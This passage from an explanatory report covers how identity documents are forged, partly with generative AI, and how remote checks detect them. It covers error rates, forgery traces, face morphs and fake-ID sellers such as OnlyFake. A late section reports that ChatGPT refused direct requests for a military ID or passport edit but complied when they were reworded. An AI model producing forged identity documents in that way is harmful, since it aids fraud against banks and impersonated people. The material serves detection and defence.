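# Forged and AI-Generated Identity Documents: How They Are Made and How They Are Detected

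## Identity documents, remote checks and detection errors

An identity document is a passport, identity card, driver's license or similar item that a state authority issues to show who its holder is. People used to present these documents in person, but a bank, employer or website will now often accept a phone photograph of one, together with a picture of the sender's face. This is called remote identity verification, and it means that a forger may need only a convincing picture of a document. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) find in their survey of the field, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, that generative AI (software that produces new images or text on request) lets people with very little technical skill make such pictures, and that the tests researchers use to rate detectors do not yet reflect this.

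The law requires banks and other financial firms to establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). In the United States, the Customer Identification Program rule contains part of this duty.

### What ties a document to a person

A driver's license reproduces part of a government record. The motor vehicle department checks who the applicant is, opens a numbered record, and issues a card with some of the record's data and a portrait, either by post or in person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes a document as "strong" evidence of identity only if its issuer follows written procedures under public oversight and delivers the document to the right person. The document must show a name, a face or other biometric characteristic, and a number or other details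 that single the person out. It must also have security features that make it hard to reproduce, and a checker must be able to compare its data with the records of the issuer or another credible source.

One of these links can fail while the others hold. If a forger changes the birth date on a license, the card no longer matches the department's record. A stolen license still matches the record in every field, but the portrait doesn't show the thief. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO Glossary* (2022), a companion to a public register of authentic documents, classes the thief's case as impersonation and lists separately authentic documents that someone obtained with false papers. Even a thorough examination of the card won't expose a document obtained this way, because the card itself is authentic.

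Physical security features make the card itself hard to copy or alter. Printers put guilloches, which are geometric patterns of fine interlaced lines, in the background because they are hard to redraw. A hologram changes color or structure when tilted. Iridescent ink contains tiny flakes of mica and shimmers as the angle changes, while fluorescent ink glows under ultraviolet light. Intaglio printing presses the paper into an engraved plate under high pressure, leaving raised print that a fingertip can feel. An anti-copy pattern hides a word among fine lines, and the word becomes visible on a photocopy. Many issuers also print or engrave the portrait directly into the card, so there is no separate photograph to peel off.

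Documents differ a good deal in how much of this they have. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies document-checking software under its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), which sort documents into five tiers. Tier 3 documents have a consistent template (the fixed layout and lettering that all documents of one type share), specific fonts and at least one feature of the kind just described; tier 4 documents have at least three. The program excludes tiers 1 and 2 on the ground that they offer too little for software and a phone to work with. Tier 1 documents have no physical security features, and the rules rate the confidence that a digital image of one can give as "nil". An ordinary payslip or course certificate would probably be in tier 1.

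### What a phone photograph keeps

Checking most of these features requires an inspector to hold the document and examine it under a lamp. A photograph shows it from only one angle and in one light. *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023), by the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, states that holograms cannot be effectively seen on photos. Video captures some of the effect of tilting, since the colors can shift from frame to frame, but ordinary color video doesn't record infrared, and the document still can't be touched. The agencies' July 2025 follow-up, *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, adds ultraviolet response and microprint to the features a remote check cannot sufficiently validate. The number of security features on a card is therefore a poor guide to how well a bank's software will perform. The FIDO Alliance gives the same warning about its tiers,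 noting that software might not check every feature a card has.

Something does survive. Das and colleagues compare the ways of capturing a document, and a flatbed scanner, at 300 to 1,200 dots per inch in even light, preserves microprint and fine patterns well. A phone adds skewed perspective, uneven light, motion blur and the losses of image compression. On the other hand a phone picture contains evidence of its own making, such as the noise of the camera's sensor, or moiré, the wavy interference pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen. A remote detector therefore works largely from indirect evidence: layout, lettering, whatever is left of the background, and traces of how the picture came about. (Reading a passport's chip avoids much of the difficulty, where the law and the equipment allow it.)

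The applicant also chooses the lighting and the camera. ANSSI and BSI point out that this can help hide attacks that better conditions would expose. A blurred picture may come from an old phone or from someone who blurred it deliberately, and the bank has to set a minimum image quality without knowing which.

### One customer's check

Suppose Dana opens a bank account from home with her US driver's license. The details of the remote identity check vary between vendors, but NIST's guidelines set out the steps more exactly than most public documents do. The guidelines are written for federal agencies, though a bank may follow them voluntarily.

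The first step is capture, in which the bank's app prompts the user for pictures of the front and back of the license. NIST requires live capture during the session, with a check that a physical document is in front of the camera. If the app cannot find a document in the frame, the attempt ends as a failure to acquire, not a finding of forgery.

Next the software identifies the document's type, which includes the country, often the state, the kind of document and the revision. The type determines which template the software compares the picture with, so a mistake at this step can make a genuine license look wrong everywhere.

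The software then reads the text, usually by optical character recognition, which turns the picture of the letters into data. ANSSI and BSI describe this as a weak point because poor light, poor focus or distortion produces wrong data, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A license typically has a barcode on the back that repeats the printed details, and the NIST rules require the software to compare the barcode with the printed text.

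The software then tests whether the document is authentic. It checks the format, fonts and visible security features, looks for signs that someone altered the card or the image, and usually combines the results into a score. NIST allows automated document checks to accept up to one in ten false documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. Those limits are loose, but the document check is not supposed to stand alone. The same guidelines require the checker to compare Dana's name, birth date and other core details with an authoritative or credible source, such as a service that queries state license records.

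Dana now takes a selfie. Software compares it with the portrait on the license, and a separate test checks for masks, printed faces and similar fakes. NIST requires the comparison to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. That rate measures chance resemblances between strangers, so it isn't directly comparable with the one in ten allowed for false documents, which people make deliberately to get through. The fairer comparison is with the limit for deliberate attacks on the face check, which is just under 7%.

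The selfie shows only that the person who took it resembles the face on the card. If a forger has put his own face on a card in Dana's name, his selfie will match it. At that point, only the authenticity tests or a portrait from the issuer's own files can catch him.

Finally, the system combines the results and accepts Dana, rejects her, or refers her to a human reviewer. NIST recommends manual review to catch errors in automated analysis, and requires reviewers to train on genuine layouts, security features and common signs of tampering. ANSSI and BSI add that people can judge whether the whole session is consistent, including the applicant's behavior. But the reviewer usually looks at the same images as the software, and the magnifiers and ultraviolet lamps that NIST lists as inspection tools can't reveal a hologram that the phone didn't record.

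### Where a false document can enter

A forger can attack this process in two broad ways. In a presentation attack, he shows the camera a false object, such as a printed copy, a screen or an altered card, and the camera photographs it normally. In an injection attack, the false picture or video never passes through that camera. NIST places this attack between the point of capture and the component that does the comparing, and Das and colleagues include false images submitted through an ordinary upload page. An attacker could also break into the bank's computers and alter the score or the logs, which no document detector can prevent.

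The distinction determines what evidence is available. A photograph of a printed copy may contain the printer's dot pattern, and a photograph of a screen may contain moiré, but an injected image need not contain either. A detector trained to find these traces may therefore pass a crude forgery that any of its other tests would have flagged. To detect injection, defenders also check for signs of a virtual camera (software that poses as a physical one), a tampered phone, or a video that fails to respond properly to a random request. NIST requires technical controls of this kind and acknowledges that live capture and presentation attack detection do not cover every case.

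The way a forger makes a document doesn't determine how he delivers it. He can print an AI-generated license on plastic and show it to the camera, or insert the image directly into the data stream. Sources don't always draw the line between presentation and injection attacks in the same place. In 2023 ANSSI and BSI counted filming manipulated images on a screen as injection, but by 2025 they listed a document replayed on a screen under presentation attacks, which is the usual practice.

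### Counting the errors

A detector can err by accepting a forgery or by rejecting a genuine document. The standard measure of the first error is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks of a given type that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine. The standard measure of the second is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine documents that it wrongly rejects. If a detector accepts 50 of 1,000 forgeries, all of one type, its APCER is 50/1,000, or 5%. If it rejects 60 of 2,000 genuine documents, its BPCER is 60/2,000, or 3%. NIST and the FIDO Alliance use closely related measures, called false accept and false reject rates.

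Neither number is a fixed property of the detector. Say the software gives every image a score from 0 (certainly an attack) to 1 (certainly genuine) and accepts everything at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more forgeries and turns away more honest people. With made-up figures for the same 1,000 forgeries and 2,000 genuine documents:

| Threshold | Forgeries accepted | APCER | Genuine documents rejected | BPCER |
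| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5% | 60 | 3% |
| 0.55 | 40 | 4% | 80 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 1% | 240 | 12% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal, here 4%. It is useful for ranking detectors, but a bank has no particular reason to operate at that threshold. Testers therefore also fix the APCER at a level someone might choose and report the resulting BPCER. That APCER is 100% divided by the number in the measure's name, so BPCER10 is the BPCER when APCER is 10%, BPCER20 when it is 5%, and BPCER100 when it is 1%. In the table, they are 1%, 3% and 12%.

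Real detectors show the same pattern. Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*, tested entries on 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico. In the track that let teams choose their own training data, the winner, from the company Incode, had an EER of 6.36%. Its BPCER10 was 2.56%, its BPCER20 9.08% and its BPCER100 23.04%, so reducing accepted attacks from one in ten to one in a hundred meant rejecting almost a quarter of the genuine cards. By contrast, Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a product that rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents in a US government test but accepted 13.8% of the false ones. Because honest applicants normally far outnumber forgers, even a small BPCER can affect many people.

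The words "of a given type" in the definition of APCER come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3. It requires testers to rate each type of attack separately. Suppose the 1,000 forgeries above had been 900 paper copies and 100 altered cards, and the detector caught every paper copy but accepted 50 of the altered cards. The pooled rate is still 5%, but the APCER for altered cards is 50%, and a forger who discovers this will switch to altered cards. The standard gives a similar example. One system always detects nine of ten attack types and never detects the tenth, for an average of 90%, while another detects 85% of every type. The first system has the better average but is less secure if attackers can learn about the tenth type and use it.

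ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a standard for biometrics such as faces and fingerprints, and it covers only attacks at the capture device. Researchers who test detectors on identity cards have borrowed its measures. In July 2025 ANSSI and BSI found no equivalent standard for document authenticity, for either presentation or injection attacks, so testers still differ over what to count as an error. The FIDO Alliance does not treat an unedited copy of a genuine document as inauthentic, and has left for later the question of whether the original was physically present. In the training images that Tapia and colleagues gave to competitors, an otherwise unaltered card shown on a laptop screen is an attack. A detector that accepted such an image would make an error in Tapia's test but not in FIDO's.

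## How forgeries are made and the traces they leave

INTERPOL's *Identity and travel document fraud* sorts document fraud by whether the document itself is genuine. Among false documents, a counterfeit is an unauthorized reproduction of a genuine document, a forgery is a genuine document that someone has altered, and a pseudo document is one without official recognition. Fraud with a genuine document means that someone obtained it by deceit, or that an impostor is using it. (INTERPOL's sense of "forgery" is narrow. Das and colleagues use the word for counterfeits as well.)

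Pseudo documents look like an existing type of document but prove neither identity nor nationality, according to slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets passport standards. They include "fantasy" documents in the names of imaginary states. LEAP's *Commonwealth DPP v Riddell*, a summary of a 2006 Australian case, describes a man's "New Hebrides Passport", which had his own photograph and several visa stamps. Its issue date was September 1997, although New Hebrides had become Vanuatu in 1980.

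Image inspection is mainly useful against counterfeits and altered documents, because the forger had to imitate or disturb something the issuer made. A pseudo document hardly needs forensic work, since checking it against a list of real issuers and their documents is enough to expose it. With a lookalike, the only visible evidence is the face. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO FAQ* tells document examiners to compare the photograph with the holder first, and then to check age, height and signature. A bank with a selfie can compare the faces reasonably well but can't check height. If someone obtained the document by deceit, even the face matches, and the evidence is in the issuer's files or the papers supporting the application.

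Actual cases often don't fit neatly into one kind. The FAQ lists swapping the photograph, or a whole page, in an otherwise genuine passport, and the new page may itself be counterfeit. The Council of the European Union's fraud model also has a separate entry for stolen blanks, which are authentic documents that a thief takes before the issuer has filled them in. The paper and security printing are real, and only the personal details are false. A picture might show that the thief printed those details the wrong way, but looking up the document number is probably more useful. INTERPOL's database of lost, stolen and revoked documents includes stolen blanks.

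Fraudsters can also switch between kinds of fraud. VisasNews reports that Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects some smuggling networks to respond to the EU's new electronic record of entries and exits by using fake documents, fraudulently obtained documents and impostors. Better image inspection would make only the fake documents harder to use.

### Four classes of forgery

Many forgeries are now made on a computer. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) cites identity-verification data in which digital forgeries made up 57.46% of detected document fraud in 2024, up from 16.7% the year before. These figures exclude undetected forgeries, and some of the rise could come from better detection of digital ones.

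Das and colleagues sort forgeries into four classes by what the forger is able to do. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements.

| Class | Skill needed | How common | How hard to detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple copies and edits | Low | Common in low-effort attacks | Low to moderate |
| Parts copied from another document of the same type | Moderate | Common in targeted fraud | Moderate |
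| Local edits by generative models | Moderate to high, but falling | Emerging and accelerating | High |
| Wholly generated documents | Low to moderate | Emerging and changing fast | Very high |

Forgery methods that take more skill are also harder to detect, except in the last row of the table, generating a whole document. This takes less skill than a good local edit because the forger can describe the document in ordinary language, while local edits have mostly required specialized tools.

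**Simple copies and edits.** A forger shows the camera a printout of a document or a screen displaying it, or covers one field of a document image and types over it. A copy of an unaltered document has the same content as the original, so its traces come from the copying.

A photograph of a screen can contain moiré because the screen and the camera's sensor are both grids. When two grids with slightly different spacing overlap, they go in and out of alignment, which produces bands much wider than the spacing of either grid. If the screen's image on the sensor has grid spacing *a*, and the sensor's pixels have spacing *b*, the bands repeat every *ab*/|*a* − *b*|. With spacings of 1.1 and 1.0 micrometers, they repeat every 11 micrometers, or eleven sensor pixels. Bands this wide are visible in the picture even though the screen's grid is too fine to see.

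Ordinary printers imitate shades of color with a regular pattern of small dots, called halftoning. The fine background lines of a genuine document are continuous, so dots there are suspicious. In the portrait, however, dots may not indicate forgery, because the Council's glossary lists inkjet printing among the methods that issuers themselves use for portraits and personal data.

Editing by hand often leaves errors in the lettering. The font or its weight is wrong, the characters are slightly too large, or the spacing is uneven, and the background lines may stop at the edge of the new text. Every photograph also has a faint grain from the sensor and image compression, with much the same pattern throughout. Typed-over text usually has a different grain or none, which leaves a less visible break in the pattern around the field.

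**Parts copied from another document.** Instead of drawing the letters, a forger can copy a portrait, a signature or a text field from another document of the same type and insert it into the target. Das and colleagues call this copy-move forgery. The font and local layout can be right because an issuer produced them, but the forger must understand the document's spacing and alignment and have some skill at combining images.

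The evidence is mostly at the border of the pasted region, which may have a visible edge or a smudge where the forger blended it away. The grain inside the region may not match the grain outside, and the light may differ slightly. After removing text, some forgers also use software that fills the gap by extending the surrounding texture. The result is smoother than a hand edit but usually has small faults in the texture. This software can't produce new lettering in the document's font.

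**Local edits by generative models.** A generative model can produce the new portrait or name directly, so the forger doesn't need a second document to copy from. Because the model has learned from examples how fonts look and backgrounds continue, the hard edges of a pasted region largely disappear. A forger can also use such a model to make one portrait that matches two people.

The remaining traces are fainter. The generated patch may have its own grain, a slight blur at its boundary, or a sudden change in the compression pattern. This kind of edit is hard to do well on identity documents because they have small text in fixed positions over dense line patterns. Das and colleagues looked at examples from FantasyID, a research dataset of edited cards, and found that some edits might pass a casual look, but many had mismatched fonts, overlapping characters, background patterns only partly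 redrawn, or blended edges around the portrait.

In a **wholly generated document**, the forger creates the entire image, including the background, layout and personal details. There is no genuine document underneath, so a detector that searches for a border between original and altered regions will find nothing, however good it is. Tests of the card's material or hologram also have nothing authentic to compare. Das and colleagues conclude that detectors have to check whether the layout follows the template, whether the fields agree with each other, and whether the contents could be valid.

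Researchers disagree about how good these images are. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested publicly available model families, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Nano-Banana, starting from both text and existing images. He concluded that they imitate a document's surface look but fail to reproduce its structural and forensic detail, and that people may be overestimating the risk of forensic-quality fakes. Six months later, Das and colleagues rated the same class of forgery as very hard to detect and its potential impact as critical.

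The disagreement arises partly because each applies a different standard. An image can fail a forensic examination and still fool a bank, because a phone photograph loses most of the detail an examiner would look for. Das and colleagues also report that images from OnlyFake, a site that sold fake licenses and passports, could pass KYC checks on major platforms. Vinogradov's finding is therefore reassuring about laboratories and border posts with proper equipment, but much less so about remote checks.

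Some image generators mark their output with a watermark or with metadata recording its origin. Das and colleagues advise verifiers not to rely on these marks. Converting the file to another format can remove them, and many systems that receive the image may not check for them.

### Printing and photographing the result again

If a forger prints a digital forgery and holds the print up to the camera, the evidence changes because the bank's app takes a new photograph.

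That new photograph has one camera's grain over its whole surface and has been compressed only once. This makes it much harder to measure sudden changes in compression or differences in grain between an edited field and its surroundings. Soft seams around a pasted portrait can fade too. Das and colleagues note that high-quality reprinting and lamination suppress some traces of generative edits. They also note that reprinting can hide the weaker signs of copied parts, although it sometimes makes a manipulation more obvious.

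Printing preserves most errors that a person could see in the original image, such as a wrong font, a misspelled name, a misaligned field or a large gap in the background pattern. Very small lettering faults may blur away if the camera's resolution is low.

The printed version also gains new traces, such as printer dots, the texture of the wrong material and uneven light. A presentation attack detector can use these even after the signs of editing have gone. They are least helpful for documents that the issuer prints on plain plastic without holograms or special inks, since a reprint on similar plastic can look plausible in both layout and surface. An injected file has none of these printing traces but keeps any digital traces the forger left.

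### Errors in generated lettering

Wrong characters are an especially useful trace because they can remain whether the forger prints the image or injects it. Das and colleagues measured how often generative models make these errors when filling in a text field on an identity document while leaving the rest of the image alone, a task known as inpainting. In 200 attempts, the characters were correct in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali.

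Das and colleagues don't name the models or say how many attempts they made in each script. If they divided the 200 about equally, 6% is roughly four fields and 12% is eight. The difference between Bengali and Chinese could then easily be chance, but the gap between those two and English is too large to be chance.

Chinese is harder to reproduce because it has thousands of characters in common use, many of which differ by a stroke or two, and an identity card prints them small. Bengali is also harder because consonants join into combined shapes and vowel signs attach on different sides of a letter, so the right shape depends on the neighboring letters. Das and colleagues found the failures most pronounced in complex personal names. In one of their examples, a model reproduced the English text plausibly but got the Chinese characters wrong, and in another it produced malformed Tamil letters.

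A malformed letter is good evidence of forgery because no issuer's font contains it. A real character in the wrong place is harder to catch because software needs the correct name for comparison, perhaps from a version in Latin letters elsewhere on the card. A forger who types the text in ordinary editing software leaves no such errors, since the font file already contains correct shapes.

Image generators have improved quickly, so the survey's figures may already be out of date. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, an April 2026 review of image generators, covers a test in which models had to put English text in two to five separate regions of one picture. Leading models had a reported word accuracy of about 0.83 to 0.87, and every system did worse as the number of regions grew. According to the review, text is the weakest ability of nearly all the models it discusses.

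At an accuracy of 0.85 per word, a card with eight words would come out entirely correct only about 27% of the time (0.85⁸) if errors were independent. Independence is a crude assumption, and a forger can discard bad results, but this low rate may be one reason to edit a single field instead of generating the whole document.

There is less recent evidence for other scripts. *WeGenBench* (2026), a set of 2,000 text-rendering prompts split evenly between Chinese and English, still describes non-English characters and dense text as a significant challenge. *GlyphPrinter* (2026) introduces 370 test cases in seven languages, which don't include Bengali or Tamil, and another 97 for complex Chinese characters. *UltraText Bench* (October 2026) tests dense bilingual text in 24 kinds of scene. These are general tests of image generation, and none repeats the survey's experiment on identity cards. The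 Chinese figure will probably become outdated sooner than the Bengali one, since developers now have several benchmarks that measure how well models render Chinese.

### Face morphing

A face morph is a portrait made from pictures of two people so that it matches other photographs of either person. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) distinguishes older morphs, which combine two faces by lining up their features, from newer ones made by generative models.

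Morphs work because face recognition has to tolerate changes in age and lighting. The software turns each portrait into a list of numbers and accepts two portraits as the same person if their lists are close enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it accepts any distance up to 1 and that two people's portraits are 1.6 apart. It will correctly tell the two people apart, but it will accept a morph halfway between them as either person, because the morph is only 0.8 from each. Lowering the limit to 0.7 would stop this morph but would also reject some honest people with old photographs.

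A morph does the most harm when a passport office accepts it in an application and prints it in a passport. The passport is genuine but obtained by deceit, and two people can use it because both will pass a comparison with its portrait. In NIST's guidelines on morph detection, Ngan and Grother (2025) trace the threat to applications that let people submit their own photos. They say the threat falls significantly when the photo is taken in a trusted setting, for instance by the passport office itself.

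In a May 2026 update on five leading developers, NIST's Mei Ngan reported that their face recognition software misses far fewer true matches than it did seven years ago, but its resistance to morphs has improved little, if at all (Biometric Update, *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*). On one test set in *Arc2Morph* (2026), 98.7% of the morphs made with one research method deceived all three commercial face recognition systems.

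Separate software looks for signs of morphing. It can examine a single image, which is all a passport office may have, or use differential detection, which compares the suspect portrait with a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border. Some morphs have odd textures around the eyes or lips, but according to CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*, others can get past both human reviewers and automated systems. Single-image detection can be very accurate when the detector has been trained on morphs made with the same software, but its accuracy drops sharply when it hasn't.

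Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) built a single-image detector that looks for irregularities in an image's frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness changes from one point to the next. They trained it only on synthetic faces. Its average equal error rate was 1.85% on the FRLL-Morph test set and 6.12% on MAD22. FRLL-Morph uses portraits of only 102 people, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how the detector would perform at a national passport office with millions of applicants.

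NIST runs a continuing test with many kinds of morph. Neurotechnology's *FATE MORPH*, a developer's page about its own entry, gives results for one type that blends only the face area. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine portraits, the best single-image detector missed 3.0% of these morphs and Neurotechnology's missed 40.9%. Flagging one honest applicant in ten would be a heavy burden for a passport office, and stricter limits on false alarms generally mean more missed morphs. (Since the test began, NIST's *FATE MORPH* has replaced the name BPCER with BSCER, for "bona fide sample classification error rate", to follow a draft international standard on morphing.)

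Ngan and Grother judge that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice. Their guidelines also cover how to investigate a portrait after the software flags it, since the person flagged may have done nothing wrong. NIST now also tests detectors on two kinds of morph made with diffusion models, the technology behind many current image generators. These morphs are newer than the forgeries used to train many of the detectors.

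## How image generators changed the price and supply of forgeries

A fraudster who can buy a finished image cheaply doesn't need to know how to forge a document. The best-documented seller is OnlyFake, a website that a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko ran from about 2021 to 2024. It charged $15 an image, about the same as other sellers were charging for plain templates, although people often cite its price as evidence of AI's effect on forgery.

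### OnlyFake

*The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes how Nazarenko began by editing scanned passports by hand. He altered the portrait and the machine-readable zone (the coded lines at the bottom of the page) almost pixel by pixel, and one good fake could take him up to a week. Later he made reusable templates, then a website that filled in each customer's details automatically. By his account, he added generative AI last, once it was widely available.

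OnlyFake's customers picked a document from a menu. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, lists driver's licenses for all fifty states, US passports, Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. The image could look like a flat scan or a photo of a card on a table. Customers paid in cryptocurrency. One image cost $15. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), a history of the site published by the detection firm Resistant AI, lists a package of 1,000 for $1,500, or $1.50 each. Indra infers that the site mainly wanted customers who commit fraud repeatedly. Cox reports that the site's customers included North Koreans who posed as IT workers.

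The site became widely known in February 2024 through 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. The reporters had the site generate a picture of a California license lying on a fluffy carpet, with details they chose. They used another of its images to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This showed that an OnlyFake image could pass a real check, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often they passed. Indra counted more than 50 companies whose checks the site's images had reportedly passed, most of them in cryptocurrency and financial services. The seller compiled that list from customers' successes to advertise the site, and had no reason to record failures.

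The number of documents OnlyFake sold is also uncertain. Prosecutors put it at 10,000 or more, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds. But 10,000 images would bring in only $150,000 at $15 each, or $15,000 at the bulk price. The site would have had to sell 80,000 images at $15 to make $1.2 million from images alone. So either the true number is far above 10,000, or much of the money came from something else, such as the templates Nazarenko also sold. A rise in the price of the cryptocurrency could also explain some of the gap.

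404 Media found the site offline soon after the first report. Indra's archived copies show it working again by April 13, 2024. The headline of dev.ua's *27-year-old Ukrainian created AI-based fake document startup OnlyFake* refers to an FBI purchase, which the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention. Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and on February 26, 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents.

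The creator of the OnlyFake website faced a maximum sentence of 15 years. In June 2026 a Manhattan federal judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, Law360 reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, cites court files showing that prosecutors dropped six other counts and that the court ordered his removal to Ukraine. Immigration officers detained him before he could leave. He now lives in Asia, according to Cox.

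### Template software or generative AI

Indra found very little evidence that AI made OnlyFake's documents themselves, and concluded that the site probably used AI only for portraits and signatures. He thought the seller's description of the site as using "neural networks" was mostly marketing.

The site's history supports him. Nazarenko's earlier websites sold ordinary templates, and by August 2021 they already advertised a "Generator 2.0" that looked almost identical to the later OnlyFake product. This was about a year before the public could download Stable Diffusion, one of the first capable image generators. In 2023, "Generator 3.0" could produce a batch of documents from a spreadsheet of names and dates. Template software routinely does this, much like a mail merge, by inserting each name in the correct font at a fixed position so that every card has the same layout. An image generator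 redraws the whole card each time and may misspell something. The carpet needn't involve AI either, since conventional graphics software can place a flat picture of a card in a photograph at the right angle.

Nazarenko's statement to Cox that he incorporated generative AI is compatible with this, because he may not have used it for the whole document. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI.

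Whether OnlyFake was mostly template software matters for Vinogradov's disagreement with Das and colleagues over wholly generated documents. If it was, its success against KYC checks is good evidence that high-quality templates with new portraits can pass, but much weaker evidence that a model can draw an entire license well enough to pass.

Generated portraits still helped forgers, because a generator can supply a new face for every card. A seller who reuses a small stock of photographs risks a bank noticing the same face under several names. But if the bank also asks for a selfie, the buyer cannot take a matching one, because the face on the card is not a real person's. OnlyFake's owner told 404 Media that he planned to add a selfie generator.

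### Other sellers

VerifTools offered much the same service. A customer supplied a passport photo and false details, and the site returned a finished image. *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, reports that prices started at $9 and that the site offered documents for all fifty states and several foreign countries. The FBI began investigating in August 2022, after it discovered a plot to get into cryptocurrency accounts with stolen identities, and its agents bought counterfeit New Mexico licenses from the site. US authorities seized two of its marketplace domains and a blog in August 2025.

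The FBI linked about $6.4 million in proceeds to VerifTools, over five times what Nazarenko agreed to forfeit. Biometric Update's *Dutch police, FBI take down fake identity document site VerifTools* also gives a minimum revenue estimate of €1.3 million (about $1.5 million), which doesn't necessarily conflict with the FBI's figure. Dutch police seized two physical servers and more than 20 virtual ones, but the operators announced on Telegram that they had relaunched at a new address. OnlyFake had also come back after about two months. Closing a website evidently doesn't reduce supply much if the operators are free and still have their templates.

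TechTreek, a Bangladesh-based business, is the most useful comparison because it sold templates without any apparent AI. According to *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver's Licenses* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Montana, its operator allegedly took more than $2.9 million from over 1,400 customers in four years; the charges are unproven. The alleged total is about $2,070 per customer, enough for roughly 150 templates at the highest of the three listed prices. If documents made up most of the sales, many of these customers were probably resellers or repeat fraudsters.

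| Seller | What the customer received | Price of one item | Money involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OnlyFake | Finished image | $15, or $1.50 in bulk | $1.2 million forfeited |
| VerifTools | Finished image | From $9 | About $6.4 million linked to the site |
| TechTreek | Template | $9.37 to $14.05 | More than $2.9 million alleged |

The prices are close together, and TechTreek's alleged sales go back to at least 2021. *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, on the blog Frank on Fraud, dates Nazarenko's $15 passports to 2020. That price is hard to reconcile with a week of work on each passport, so these may have been templates or quick edits. Either way, low prices seem to predate good image generators. OnlyFake and VerifTools added convenience, because a template buyer still has to fill in the details and make the result look like a photograph.

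Some recent sellers charge even less. The Pioneer's *2 booked for running inter-State racket involving fake Government ID documents* (2026) describes a test purchase by police in Delhi. The officers paid 100 rupees, a little over a dollar, into an account on an Indian website and used the account to make two forged cards with fictitious details. One was an Aadhaar card, which bears India's national identity number. Its QR code contained only what the officers had typed in and had no link to the official database, so a checker who looked up the number would have had a good chance of detecting the forgery.

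Forgers also imitate documents that exist only on a phone. In October 2026 Polish police detained 21 people over an app that generated fake digital IDs. Minors allegedly helped distribute it, according to *Polish police detain 21 over fake digital ID app* (Salimov, 2026).

All these sellers compete with thieves who sell scans of real IDs. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports an offer of stolen scans that allegedly came from a breach at IDScan.net, a company that scans IDs. A stolen scan contains no editing errors, but like a stolen license, it shows someone else's face. Cheap forgeries are most attractive when a fraudster needs a different name or portrait.

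### General chatbots

With general image generators, people could make forgeries themselves instead of buying them from a seller. OpenAI added a much-improved generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and within days users in India were posting pictures of Aadhaar cards and PAN (tax number) cards they had made with it. In April the Polish investor Borys Musielak posted a generated copy of his own passport. He said it had taken him five minutes and predicted that most automated KYC systems would accept it. That November an engineer in Bengaluru used Google's Nano Banana Pro to make PAN and Aadhaar cards for an imaginary person.

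The demonstrations show how little skill it now takes to make a plausible picture. They don't establish how well one would do against a bank's checks, since people post their best results and a small picture on social media hides most faults. Musielak also had a genuine passport of the right type to copy, which a fraudster often lacks.

In September 2025 the South Korean security company Genians attributed a July email campaign to Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The emails posed as messages from a defense institution about military identity cards, and carried malicious software and a picture of a card. Genians concluded that the attackers had made the picture with ChatGPT, partly because a detection tool rated it 98% likely to be a deepfake. The case is good evidence that attackers use chatbots to make false IDs. It is not much evidence about remote identity verification,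 because the picture only had to look real enough for a busy reader to open a file, which is a lower standard than a bank's check.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit fraud and impersonation, and Google's policy for generative AI prohibits frauds, scams and other deceptive actions. Their models also refuse some requests, but a refusal can depend on the wording. The security firm Genians found that ChatGPT refused a direct request for a military ID but could comply with a differently worded one. Cato Networks, another security firm, reported a similar result in April 2025 when it asked ChatGPT to alter a picture of a passport. Neither firm measured how often refusals fail, and newer models may behave differently.

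A model that judges requests mostly by their wording will block some honest ones and allow some fraudulent ones, because a picture of an identity card can have honest uses. Imperfect refusals can still be useful. They probably hinder a seller who needs 1,000 consistent images more than a person who needs one and can keep trying. They have little effect on models that people download and run on their own computers, where the developer never sees the request.

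### When a forgery pays

A simple calculation shows why the price matters. An attempt pays on average if

pass rate × value > cost,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed and the value is what the fraudster gets from a success. The break-even pass rate is the cost divided by the value.

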